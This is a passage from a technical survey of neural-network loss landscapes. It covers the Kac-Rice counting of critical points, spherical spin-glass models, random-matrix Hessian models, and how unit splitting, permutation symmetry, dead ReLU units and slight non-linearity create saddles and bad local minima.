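Just above $\varepsilon=-2$, the index grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from $-2$. The semicircle density falls to zero as the square root of the distance from its edge, so the area within a small distance $\delta$ of the edge is proportional to $\delta^{3/2}$.

Computer studies of glass-forming liquids had instead found that the index rises linearly with the energy, up to an index of about 0.1. The researchers let a simulated liquid reach equilibrium, froze it and searched for critical points nearby. Bray and Dean suggested that their result may differ because the energy surface of a liquid may not resemble a Gaussian field, or because this preparation may bias the sample, whereas their own calculation uses the counting measure, which weights all critical points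 equally.

### The Kac-Rice formula

Calculations of this kind start from the Kac-Rice formula. For a random loss $L$ on a region $D$ of weight space, the expected number of critical points with index $k$ and loss at most $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal N_k(u)]=\int_D p_\theta(0)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\det H(\theta)|\;\mathbf 1\{\text{index}=k\}\;\mathbf 1\{L(\theta)\le u\}\;\Big|\;\nabla L(\theta)=0\Big]\,d\theta.$$

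Its factors have these roles:

- $p_\theta(0)$ is the probability density of the gradient at the value zero. It measures how often the gradient at $\theta$ comes close to vanishing.
- $|\det H|$ corrects for how fast the gradient changes. In one dimension, a derivative that crosses zero with slope $s$ stays within $\pm\delta$ of zero over a length of $2\delta/|s|$. Steep crossings take up less room, and multiplying by $|s|$ makes every crossing count exactly once. In $N$ dimensions the determinant does the same for volumes.
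- The two indicators equal 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so only critical points of the chosen index and loss contribute.
- The expectation averages over all the random functions whose gradient at $\theta$ is zero, and the integral adds up the contributions of every $\theta$.

Let $L(x)=a\cos x+b\sin x$ on a circle, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. At every $x$ the derivative is a standard Gaussian, with density $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ at zero. The second derivative is an independent standard Gaussian with average absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Multiplying this average by the density gives $1/\pi$, and integrating over the circle's length of $2\pi$ gives an expected 2 critical points, which matches the curve's one maximum and one minimum. Because $L''=-L$, a critical point with negative loss is always a minimum. The negative correlation between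 height and curvature in a Gaussian field is a weaker version of this relation.

For Bray and Dean's fields, the integrand is the same at every point, and the gradient is independent of both the loss and the Hessian, so we only need to average $|\det H|$ over the random matrices with the chosen loss and index. A shift of $\bar\lambda$ has a probability of about $e^{-N\bar\lambda^2/2}$, but it also increases the determinant by a factor of $e^{N\bar\lambda^2/4}$. The number of critical points with that shift is therefore proportional to $e^{-N\bar\lambda^2/4}$. Minima need $\bar\lambda\ge2$, so they make up a fraction of about $e^{-N}$ of all critical points.

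| Assumption | Chance that all $N$ eigenvalues are positive | $N=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | $2^{-N}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| GOE matrix | $3^{-N^2/4}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| Gaussian field, random point | $e^{-2N}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Gaussian field, random critical point | $e^{-N}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |

Every row except the first gives a leading-order result for large $N$. For Gaussian fields, the coin-flip argument therefore gives the right kind of dependence on $N$, although its reasoning is wrong. A critical point drawn uniformly at random is almost always a saddle of average height, with about half its Hessian eigenvalues negative.

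The formula gives an average count, which can differ greatly from the typical one. If one random function in a million has a billion minima and the others have none, the average is a thousand. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a function has any minimum of a given kind is at most the expected number of such minima. A small average can therefore rule out bad minima with high probability, but a large average does not prove that they are present.

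### The spherical spin glass

A spin glass is a magnet whose atomic spins interact with random strengths. In the spherical $p$-spin model, a simplified version, the state is a list of $N$ numbers $\sigma_i$ whose squares add up to $N$, and the energy is

$$H(\sigma)=\frac{1}{N^{(p-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p}J_{i_1\dots i_p}\,\sigma_{i_1}\cdots\sigma_{i_p},$$

where the couplings $J$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, used the Kac-Rice formula to count its critical points by energy and index.

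For $p=2$ the energy is a quadratic form, and the critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix, each taken with both signs. There are $2N$ of them, two for each index from 0 to $N-1$, so a critical point drawn uniformly at random is a minimum with probability $1/N$.

For $p\ge3$, the average number of critical points grows exponentially, as $(p-1)^{N/2}$, and a fraction of about $e^{-N(p-2)/p}$ are minima. With $p=3$ and $N=1000$, there are about $10^{150}$ critical points, and roughly one in $10^{145}$ is a minimum. Saddles of index 1, or any other fixed index, are about as rare as minima, because nearly all critical points have an index that grows with $N$.

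The minima lie in a narrow band of energies between $-E_0N$ and $-E_\infty N$, where $E_\infty=2\sqrt{(p-1)/p}$. For $p=3$ the band runs from about $-1.657N$ to $-1.633N$. Below it there are almost certainly no critical points at all, and above it every critical point has a large index. Within the band, the average number of critical points with index $k$ and energy below $uN$ grows as

$$\exp\Big[N\Big(\tfrac12\ln(p-1)-\tfrac{p-2}{4(p-1)}u^2-(k+1)\,I(u)\Big)\Big],\qquad I(u)=\frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\!\!\sqrt{z^2-E_\infty^2}\,dz.$$

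Each additional negative eigenvalue multiplies the count by $e^{-N I(u)}$, so minima outnumber saddles throughout the band. This produces layers. For $p=3$, there are only minima from $-1.657N$ to about $-1.653N$. Above that, saddles of index 1 also appear, then saddles of index 2, and so on. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) describes similar layers for random fields on flat regions instead of spheres.

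Minima dominate the band only when $N$ is very large. In the middle of the band, at $u=-1.645$, $I(u)$ is only about 0.0012. To leading order, saddles of index 1 are about 30% as numerous as minima there when $N=1000$, and become negligible only at around $N=10{,}000$. Most of the minima lie near the top of the band, since the average count rises with energy. Auffinger and colleagues conjecture that this holds for typical spin glasses as well as on average. A uniform draw over minima alone would then give an energy only about 1.5% above the lowest.

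### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

The small gap between a typical minimum and the best one suggested a reason large networks train well. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) used a series of simplifications to turn a ReLU network into a spherical spin glass. Their network has $H$ layers of weights, one output and no biases.

1. Write the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input, times the product of its $H$ weights, times a switch that is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. This step is exact.
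2. Replace the inputs by independent standard Gaussian numbers, with a separate number for each path.
3. Treat every switch as an independent coin flip with the same probability, and average over the flips.
4. Assume that the network has only $\Lambda=\Psi^{1/H}$ different weights, where $\Psi$ is the number of paths, and that every ordered product of $H$ of them occurs equally often.
5. Fix the sum of the squared weights.
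6. Choose the absolute loss or the hinge loss, two common losses for yes-or-no problems, which now reduce to a constant plus a multiple of the output.

The result is the energy of a spherical spin glass with $p=H$ and $N=\Lambda$. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent in a large network easily passes high-index saddles and ends in the band of low critical points, where the minima are almost equally good.

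Steps 2 and 3 are the hardest to defend. A network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units has 2,500 paths, and step 2 replaces its 100 input values with 2,500 independent ones. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which units are active, but in step 3 a change in the weights cannot switch a unit on or off. The labels also drop out of the problem. Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), who later used the model in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, explicitly assume that the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs. The number of training examples does not appear in the model either, so the model cannot distinguish an over-parameterised network from one with too few weights. Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were "possibly unrealistic". In a 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*,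 Huang and Deng write that variable independence and redundancy "remain unverified for practical architectures".

Choromanska and colleagues also ran experiments on MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with 25 to 500 units in a single hidden layer, starting from uniformly random weights. After rescaling to make the sizes comparable, they found that final losses varied less as the networks grew, and the poor results that were common at 25 units became rare. Spin glasses with 25 to 500 variables behaved similarly under gradient descent, and their final energies concentrated near $-E_\infty$ as the number of variables grew. They computed Hessians for trained networks with up to 100 hidden units, and at most about 1% of the eigenvalues were negative.

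These experiments are weak evidence for the spin-glass explanation. Each final loss comes from a training run, so the distribution of final losses reflects the basin measure and cannot show how many bad minima exist. The results would look the same if a large network had many bad minima with tiny basins. The theory also does not fit the networks in the experiments, because they have one hidden layer. That means $H=2$, and the corresponding spin glass has only $2\Lambda$ critical points, two of them minima, and no band.

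Choromanska and colleagues compared test losses, whereas the theory concerns training loss. The correlation between the two across the 1,000 runs fell from 0.76 to 0.41 as networks grew from 25 to 500 hidden units, so the run with the lowest training loss became less likely to do best on new data. They concluded that searching for the global minimum is of little practical use.

Becker and colleagues used the same model to study depth. With equally wide layers, they calculate that the spin glass has

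$$\frac{(H-1)^\Lambda-1}{H-2}$$

critical points. If the number of weights stays at 400, this is about 22,000 for $H=3$, 520,000 for $H=6$ and 37,000 for $H=21$, so the count rises with depth and then falls. The formula comes from counting the solutions of polynomial equations, and such counts include complex solutions, which are not real settings of the weights. The average number of real critical points that Auffinger and colleagues found grows only as $(H-1)^{\Lambda/2}$, so the formula is better read as an upper limit.

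A comparison with an actual network suggests that the simplifications make the formula undercount critical points. For 72 weights in four layers, the formula gives about 130 critical points, or 260 counting both signs. The chemical-physics search in *Perspective* found 13,298 minima in a network with three hidden layers and 72 weights. The two networks have different shapes and activation functions, but the search found more than fifty times the larger figure without counting high-index saddles.

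### A Hessian in two parts

Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri took a different approach in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (2017). They modelled the Hessian itself instead of the loss. Let $r_i$ be the error on example $i$, $m$ the number of examples and $L=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_i r_i^2$ the loss. The Hessian is then a sum of two matrices:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla r_i\,\nabla r_i^\top}_{H_0}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m r_i\,\nabla^2 r_i}_{H_1}.$$

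$H_0$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature must come from $H_1$, which is proportional to the errors and vanishes when the fit is perfect. In the two-weight network, $H_1$ has zeros on the diagonal and $ab-1$ off it. It is zero on the curve of global minima, and at the origin it is the whole Hessian and produces the saddle. This gives a reason for index and loss to rise together, whether or not the loss is a random function.

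To get numbers, Pennington and Bahri replace $H_0$ by a random matrix of the form $JJ^\top/m$, where $J$ has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, and $H_1$ by an independent GOE matrix whose size grows with the loss $\varepsilon$. The spectrum of the sum depends only on $\varepsilon$ and on $\phi$, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Below a critical loss

$$\varepsilon_c=\tfrac1{16}\left(1-20\phi-8\phi^2+(1+8\phi)^{3/2}\right)$$

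every eigenvalue is positive, so every critical point is a minimum. Just above it, the fraction of negative eigenvalues is

$$\alpha\approx\alpha_0(\phi)\left|\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c}{\varepsilon_c}\right|^{3/2},$$

with the same exponent as in a Gaussian field and for the same reason.

When there are far more examples than weights, $\phi\approx0$ and $H_0$ is close to the identity matrix. The Hessian's spectrum is then a semicircle centred on 1 with radius $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and its lower edge reaches zero at a critical loss of $\varepsilon=1/8$. At a loss of 0.2, about 5.6% of the eigenvalues are negative, and at 0.5 about 19.6%. As $\phi$ grows, the critical loss falls to 0.044 at $\phi=1/4$, 0.011 at $\phi=1/2$ and zero at $\phi=1$. With more weights than examples, $H_0$ has zero eigenvalues and any error makes some of the Hessian's eigenvalues negative, so under this model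 an over-parameterised network has no local minima with nonzero loss.

Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported the 3/2 power. But their model gives the spectrum that a critical point would have at a given loss, not how many such points exist. In a real network, the same weights and data determine both parts of the Hessian, so they are not independent. Huang and Deng note that the Hessians of trained networks have a few very large eigenvalues, and that the rest of the spectrum has more extreme values than the standard random-matrix law allows.

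### Counting the minima of learning problems

A real training loss is a sum over examples and is not a Gaussian field, so for a long time nobody could apply the Kac-Rice formula to it precisely. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, derived an upper bound on the average number of minima for a broad class of such losses. They assume Gaussian inputs and let the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The model may depend on the input only through a fixed number of weighted sums, as in networks with a few hidden units. They tested the bound on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and never have separate minima, and proved that it does not allow exponentially many minima, as a looser bound could have. They also obtained the exact error of the solution for large $n$ and $d$.

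"Trivialisation" is the change from a rugged surface to one without superfluous critical points. More data can cause it because the training loss is an average over examples. With enough examples, the loss, its gradient and its Hessian all come close to their expected values on new data. If the expected loss has a single minimum, the training loss then has only one too. Earlier general proofs needed a number of examples proportional to $d\log d$. For models with a single weighted sum, *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) showed that a constant multiple of $d$ is enough for a weaker form, "rate trivialization", in which the average number of minima no longer grows exponentially and all minima share the same large-scale properties, such as their training loss. Montanari and Saeed expect that there is only one minimum, but have not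 proved it.

They illustrated the change with Tukey regression, which fits a line using a loss that levels off for large errors. This limits the influence of outliers but makes the loss non-convex. With $d=200$, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets. When $n/d$ was high enough, all the starts led to the same solution, but below a fairly sharp threshold they led to very different ones.

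Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, calculated such a threshold for phase retrieval. The task is to recover a hidden direction $\theta^*$ from measurements $x_i\cdot\theta^*$ whose signs are missing. Their loss for one measurement is

$$\frac{(y^2-y_*^2)^2}{a+y_*^2},\qquad y=x\cdot\theta,\quad y_*=x\cdot\theta^*,\quad a=0.01.$$

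Bad minima matter most where $\theta$ is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, because in high dimensions a random start is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. For perpendicular $\theta$, the calculation gives a band of losses that contains the bad minima, as in the spin glass. The band narrows as $n/d$ grows and disappears when $n/d$ reaches about 7.49, which is about 3,800 measurements for a direction with 512 components.

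The true threshold is lower than 7.49, because the first calculation tracks the overall distribution of Hessian eigenvalues and can miss a single negative one that separates from the rest. A second calculation showed that the apparent minima acquire such an eigenvalue, with a direction of descent that leads towards $\theta^*$. The apparent minima with the highest loss acquire it first, at a ratio of 2.76, and those with the lowest loss acquire it last, at 4.39. Between 4.39 and 7.49, the points that the first calculation counts as minima are therefore saddles, which is why gradient descent can succeed well before 7.49. Trivialisation here removes the bad minima, but other saddles with few descending directions remain at every finite ratio.

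Below the threshold, Maillard and colleagues compared the counting measure with training by running gradient descent with $d=512$ and examining the minima where it got stuck. The average loss of these minima lay inside the calculated band, close to the loss at which minima are most numerous, and their Hessian spectra matched the calculated ones. In this problem, uniform sampling over minima therefore gives a good description of the minima where training gets stuck. These were not ordinary training runs, however, because Maillard and colleagues held the overlap with $\theta^*$ fixed for the first 60,000 steps to imitate much larger $d$. The agreement would follow if a minimum's basin size did not depend on its loss, but they describe the sizes of these basins as an open problem.

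The thresholds in both studies require several times more examples than weights. Over-parameterised networks have more weights than examples, so these results do not rule out bad minima in them.

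## Where saddles and bad minima come from in non-linear networks

Unlike the random functions of the previous section, real networks have units, layers and activation functions, and this structure creates saddles and bad minima of its own. Most of the mechanisms are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Splitting a unit

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, $f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, and treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Let $e_\nu$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $\nu$, which for squared error is proportional to the error. The gradient for unit $i$ is

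$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=\sum_\nu e_\nu\,\sigma(w_i^\top x_\nu),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=v_i\sum_\nu e_\nu\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x_\nu)\,x_\nu .$$

Suppose we replace one unit, with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, by two units that both have incoming weights $w$ and whose outgoing weights are $sv$ and $(1-s)v$. The output stays the same for every input, so every $e_\nu$ is unchanged. The derivative with respect to either outgoing weight is the same as for the original unit, and the derivatives with respect to the two sets of incoming weights are $s$ and $1-s$ times the original. If the narrow network was at a critical point, all of these derivatives are zero, so the wider network has a critical point for every real number $s$. These points form a straight line if $v\neq0$.

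Fukumizu and Amari proved this in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) extended it to any number of layers and outputs. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the general result the embedding principle: a network's loss surface contains the critical points of every narrower network of the same depth. Each extra unit usually adds a dimension, so a line becomes a plane and then a higher-dimensional flat piece. A wide network without a weight penalty therefore has infinitely many critical points, and any count has to treat each flat piece as one item.

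Whether a point on the line is a minimum or a saddle depends on what happens when the two copies move apart. Change their incoming weights to $w+(1-s)u$ and $w-su$ for some small vector $u$. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the second-order change in the loss is

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,s(1-s)\,u^\top G\,u,\qquad G=v\sum_\nu e_\nu\,\sigma''(w^\top x_\nu)\,x_\nu x_\nu^\top .$$

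The factor $s(1-s)$ is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside. Suppose the narrow network was at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If $G$ has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle, except possibly the two where one copy has no outgoing weight. If all of $G$'s eigenvalues are positive, the points with $0<s<1$ are local minima and those outside are saddles. If they are all negative, the reverse holds. A bad minimum of the narrow network can thus become a segment of bad minima in the wider one.

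A network with several outputs has more directions that can lower the loss, because outgoing weight can shift from one copy to the other by a different amount for each output. Combining such a shift with a change in $u$ usually lowers the loss. Fukumizu and colleagues prove, under conditions on $G$, that splitting a neuron in this way always turns a minimum into a saddle unless the narrow network already fits the data perfectly.

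Zhang and colleagues observed this in a tanh network with two hidden units. After they trained it on one-dimensional data until the gradient was about $10^{-14}$, all the Hessian's eigenvalues were positive. Splitting one unit into two produced a point with one negative eigenvalue, and splitting it into three produced a point with two. The formula gives this pattern if $G$ has a single negative eigenvalue, because each extra copy adds another set of eigenvalues with the same signs.

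Training also seems to pass near such points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 500 tanh units on 50 examples, and it stalled while its output closely matched the best fit of a one-unit network. A ReLU network with 400 units stalled in a similar way on 1,000 handwritten digits. Merging the units whose incoming weights were nearly parallel left 58 units, and the merged and original networks classified about 98.5% of 10,000 test images the same way. Both runs started from small weights, so they do not show how often this happens with ordinary initialization.

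### Swapping two units

Between two reordered copies of the same minimum, the surface needs a pass. Şimşek and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables that doesn't change when they trade places:

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\ln\!\Big(1+\tfrac12\big[(w_1+w_2-3)^2+(w_1w_2-2)^2\big]\Big).$$

Its global minima are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. Swapping the variables leaves the loss unchanged, so at any point on the diagonal $w_1=w_2$ the gradient points along the diagonal. The lowest point on the diagonal is therefore a critical point of the function. Setting the derivative along the diagonal to zero gives $w^3=3$, so $w_1=w_2\approx1.442$, where the loss is about 0.0098. Moving the variables apart by equal amounts keeps their sum fixed and lowers their product from 2.08 towards 2, which reduces the loss, so the point is a saddle. The function has no other critical points.

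This argument is a case of the principle of symmetric criticality. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) applies the principle to networks, where it implies that a minimum of the loss among symmetric weights is a critical point among all weights. Here "symmetric" means that two hidden units are identical, which is the case $s=1/2$ of unit splitting.

In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) used the argument to build paths between equivalent minima.

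1. Start at a minimum and choose two units in the same layer.
2. Reduce the distance between their incoming weights a little, then run gradient descent on everything else. Repeat until the distance is zero.
3. Shift outgoing weight from one unit to the other, at constant loss, until the two units are identical.
4. Exchange their labels, which now changes nothing, and retrace the path to the other minimum.

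There must be a saddle somewhere on this path, though not necessarily at the meeting point, which can be a local minimum. Brea and colleagues followed such paths in networks fitted to handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 10 to 25 units. In most cases the loss rose all the way to the meeting point, which suggests this point was the saddle. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and accuracy on the training set fell only slightly along the path.

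In a layer of $n$ units, each critical point of a network with one unit fewer gives $\frac{n-1}{2}\,n!$ meeting points, because any of its $n-1$ units can be duplicated and swapping the two duplicates changes nothing. For $n=100$, that is 49.5 times the $n!$ copies of a global minimum. Each critical point of a network with two units fewer gives about 1,205 times $n!$, and for $K$ fewer units the ratio grows like $n^K$.

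These ratios compare saddles with isolated global minima. Once a network has more units than it needs, its perfect fits multiply as well. Suppose that three hidden units are just enough to fit the data and that a fourth is added. The fourth can copy one of the three, which gives $3\cdot4!/2=36$ arrangements, or it can have no effect on the output, which gives another 24. The global minima then consist of 60 connected flat pieces. A critical point of a two-unit network gives $2^4-2=14$ pieces, one for every way to assign four units to two roles with both roles filled. If the one-unit and two-unit networks each have a single class of critical points, the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues give these totals:

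| Hidden units | Pieces of perfect fit | Pieces from narrower networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 60 | 15 |
| 5 | 450 | 31 |

For a harder task, the changeover comes at a larger width. If a perfect fit needs 30 units and the network has 31, critical pieces from 29-unit networks outnumber the perfect fits by about 6.6 to 1, and those from 28-unit networks by about 30 to 1. With 300 units, all the narrower networks together contribute less than 0.004% as many pieces as the perfect fits, provided that they do not have too many critical points of their own. A uniform draw over pieces would therefore nearly always give a non-global critical point in the 31-unit network and a perfect fit in the 300-unit network.

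Şimşek and colleagues count only the critical points that symmetry produces, and there may be others. Their training runs are consistent with the counts. On data from a four-unit network, networks with five units found a perfect fit from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 units always did. But the counts don't measure how many starting points lead to each piece, so they cannot alone explain why wide networks succeed.

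### Flat saddles from depth

A third source of saddles is the multiplication of weights in successive layers. Adding one more layer to the two-weight network makes the loss $\frac12(abc-1)^2$. Every first derivative then has a product of two weights as a factor, and every second derivative has at least one weight as a factor, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss nearby is about $\frac12-abc$, which falls when $abc$ is positive and rises when it is negative. The loss falls much more slowly than in the two-weight network, however. Setting every weight to 0.1 lowers it by about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for two weights.

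Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, shows that non-linear networks with at least four layers of weights have families of points like this. They arise when the weights of the output layer and two other layers are zero, along with certain biases. The activation function must be smooth and equal to zero at zero, as tanh is. At these points one eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive and the rest are zero. Their index is therefore 0, so a search that classifies critical points by index alone would mistake any saddles among them for minima. Existing guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddles efficiently require a negative eigenvalue, so they do not cover these points.

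### Units that are off for every training input

All the critical points so far lie on sets with no volume, so a random draw of weights never lands on one. In ReLU networks, critical points can occupy a set with positive volume. With a ReLU, the two-weight network's output is $a\max(bx,0)$, and the single example is still $x=1$, $y=1$. Whenever $b$ is negative, the unit is off, the output is 0 and the loss is 1/2. Small changes in either weight don't change the loss, so the gradient is zero throughout this region. A uniform draw from $[-2,2]^2$ has a 1/2 chance of landing there, and every point in the region is a bad local minimum, although a completely flat one.

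Training can also switch off a unit that starts active. As before, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow while $b$ is positive. If $a<-b$ at the start, $b$ reaches 0 before the output can become positive, so the unit switches off and training stops. This happens for another eighth of the square. In total, 62.5% of starts end at a loss of 1/2 and 37.5% reach a perfect fit, whereas nearly every start succeeded without the ReLU.

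This example is extreme because it has one unit and one training input. With $n$ such units, the chance that all of them start switched off is $2^{-n}$, about one in a thousand for ten units. More varied training inputs also make a unit less likely to be off for all of them. A single unit that is off in a network that otherwise works doesn't harm the fit, but it adds flat directions to the loss around that point.

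Dead units also preserve bad minima. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if a narrow ReLU network is at a local minimum, adding dead units, which are off for every training input, gives a local minimum of the wider network with the same loss. The loss near this point doesn't depend on the new units, so each one adds as many flat directions as it has weights. Widening a ReLU network therefore can't eliminate its bad minima, although splitting a unit may turn one into a saddle.

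### Bad minima that training finds often

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that bad minima exist even when the data come from a network of the same kind as the one in training. Their target is a sum of $k$ ReLU units whose weight vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The trained network is a sum of $n$ such units, and its loss is

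$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\max(w_i^\top x,0)-\sum_{i=1}^k\max(v_i^\top x,0)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the inputs $x$ are standard Gaussian. The average runs over all possible inputs, so a unit with non-zero weights is never off for all of them and the mechanism of the previous section cannot operate. It also means that the training loss equals the error on new data, and the two meanings of "bad" coincide.

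Nobody had a formula for these minima, so Safran and Shamir combined numerical search with a proof by computer.

1. They ran gradient descent from a random start until the gradient was almost zero, and kept the end point if its loss was well above zero.
2. They computed a bound $\epsilon$ on the size of the gradient there, a lower bound $\lambda>0$ on the Hessian's eigenvalues and a bound $B$ on the third derivatives. They used exact arithmetic so that rounding errors could not spoil the proof.
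3. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance $t$ in any direction changes the loss by at least $-\epsilon t+\frac12\lambda t^2-\frac16Bt^3$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive on some small sphere around the point, so the ball inside the sphere contains a local minimum.
4. The loss can change only a little within the ball, so the minimum's loss is also above zero and it cannot be global.

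The proof covers every $k$ from 6 to 20 with $n=k$. For $k=6$, there is a minimum within about $10^{-7}$ of the computed point, and its loss is at least 0.025.

Safran and Shamir then ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20, from Gaussian starting weights, and recorded how often it ended at a verified bad minimum:

| Units in the target, $k$ | Network with $k$ units | Network with $k+1$ units |
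|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

These are direct estimates of the basin measure, and they show that bad minima do not always have small basins. At $k=20$, 94% of runs failed. One extra unit helped a great deal for small targets, but less as the target grew. With two or more extra units, no run failed at any target size up to 20. Given the trend in the last column, two extra units may well be too few for larger targets, a possibility Safran and Shamir leave open.

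The minima are only modestly bad. At $k=20$ their average loss was 0.033, compared with about 35 for a network with all its weights at zero, so training learned nearly all of the target but stopped short of a perfect fit.

### The symmetry of these minima

The three runs that failed at $k=6$ all ended at the same point, up to reordering. Five of the six units nearly match one target unit each, with a weight of 0.987 along their own target and 0.308 along the sixth target. The remaining unit points away from the sixth target, with a weight of −0.60. No unit matches that target, but the six weights along it sum to $5\times0.308-0.60\approx0.94$, close to the correct total of 1.

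This arrangement is highly symmetric. Relabelling the target directions and the units together, which can be done in $6!=720$ ways, doesn't change the loss. All 720 relabellings leave the perfect fit unchanged, and the $5!=120$ that keep the sixth target in place leave the bad minimum unchanged. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) reports that Arjevani and Field found that the critical points training reaches in this model typically keep a symmetry group that is as large as possible without being the full one. They used this to write the points as power series in $k^{-1/2}$, valid for general $k$, and to calculate their Hessian spectra. They also proved that adding units turns these minima into saddles by giving the Hessian negative eigenvalues there, which fits the drop in failures that Safran and Shamir observed.

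Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove for the same model that the loss is bowl-shaped near a perfect fit when there are no extra units ($n=k$), but not when there is even one. With extra units, the slope still leads back towards the minimum in most directions, which under some technical conditions guarantees that gradient descent succeeds.

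Liu's own contribution is a test for symmetric critical points that doesn't require finding them first. It builds on degree theory, which adds up the critical points in a region, counting each as +1 if its index is even and −1 if it is odd. If there are no critical points on the region's boundary, the gradient on the boundary determines the total. In the two-variable example above, the two minima and the saddle give $1+1-1=1$, the same total as a simple bowl. Liu's index keeps a separate integer for each type of symmetry. A nonzero integer proves that the region contains a critical point with at least that symmetry. A zero is inconclusive because contributions can cancel. The index also doesn't determine whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. The test works for any architecture with a smooth enough loss, including transformers, but the theory excludes the continuous rescaling symmetry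 of ReLU networks.

### How little non-linearity it takes

Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that every local minimum of a linear network of any depth, meaning one without activation functions, is global under squared error. This extends Baldi and Hornik's result for two layers. Sun and colleagues outline a later, simpler proof. The layers of a linear network multiply to a single matrix, whose only restriction is that its rank cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. Finding the best such matrix is a problem without bad local minima, and the proof shows that splitting the matrix into layers doesn't add any. The proof needs only mild conditions on the data.

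Even a small non-linearity is enough to break this, as Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved in 2019. For ReLU units the reason is easy to see. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with answers 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units fit them exactly, because $|x|=\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$. Now consider

$$f(x)=\tfrac16\max(x+2,0)+\tfrac16\max(2-x,0).$$

Both units are on for all three inputs, so the network is linear on the data and outputs 2/3 for each input. This is the best straight-line fit, with an average squared error of 2/9. Small changes in the weights leave both units on, so the network stays linear on the data and cannot do better, which makes this point a bad local minimum. The same construction works for a ReLU network of any width, as long as it can represent the best linear fit with its units on and the data do not lie on a straight line.

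Smooth activation functions do not rule out bad minima either. In the 1990s researchers believed they had proved that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, and at least as many hidden units as training examples, has no bad local minima. Ding, Li and Sun showed that this is false. For any width and any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, some choice of target outputs gives the loss a bad local minimum. They proved similar results for deep networks with many other smooth activation functions, given enough examples relative to the input dimension. The proofs use target outputs chosen to create bad minima, so they don't establish how often such minima occur with real data sets.

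### Bad minima without bad basins

Proponents of the old proof showed that from any point, a tiny nudge is enough to reach a path along which the loss falls to a global minimum. They wrongly concluded that there could be no bad local minima. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample with one unit and one training example, whose loss is $(1-v\,\phi(w))^2$ with the activation function $\phi(z)=-(z-1)^2/8$. At $v=w=1$ the output is 0 and the loss is 1. This point is a bad local minimum because nearby $v$ is positive and $\phi(w)$ is never positive, so the output cannot rise above 0 and the loss cannot fall below 1.

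But the loss is also exactly 1 at $w=1$ for every value of $v$. If $v$ moves along this level line to −8 and $w$ then moves to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the loss falls to zero. The minimum therefore lies on a flat region that can be left without increasing the loss. A bad basin, by contrast, is a bounded region that contains no global minimum and in which the loss is lower than at every point just outside, so any path out must increase the loss.

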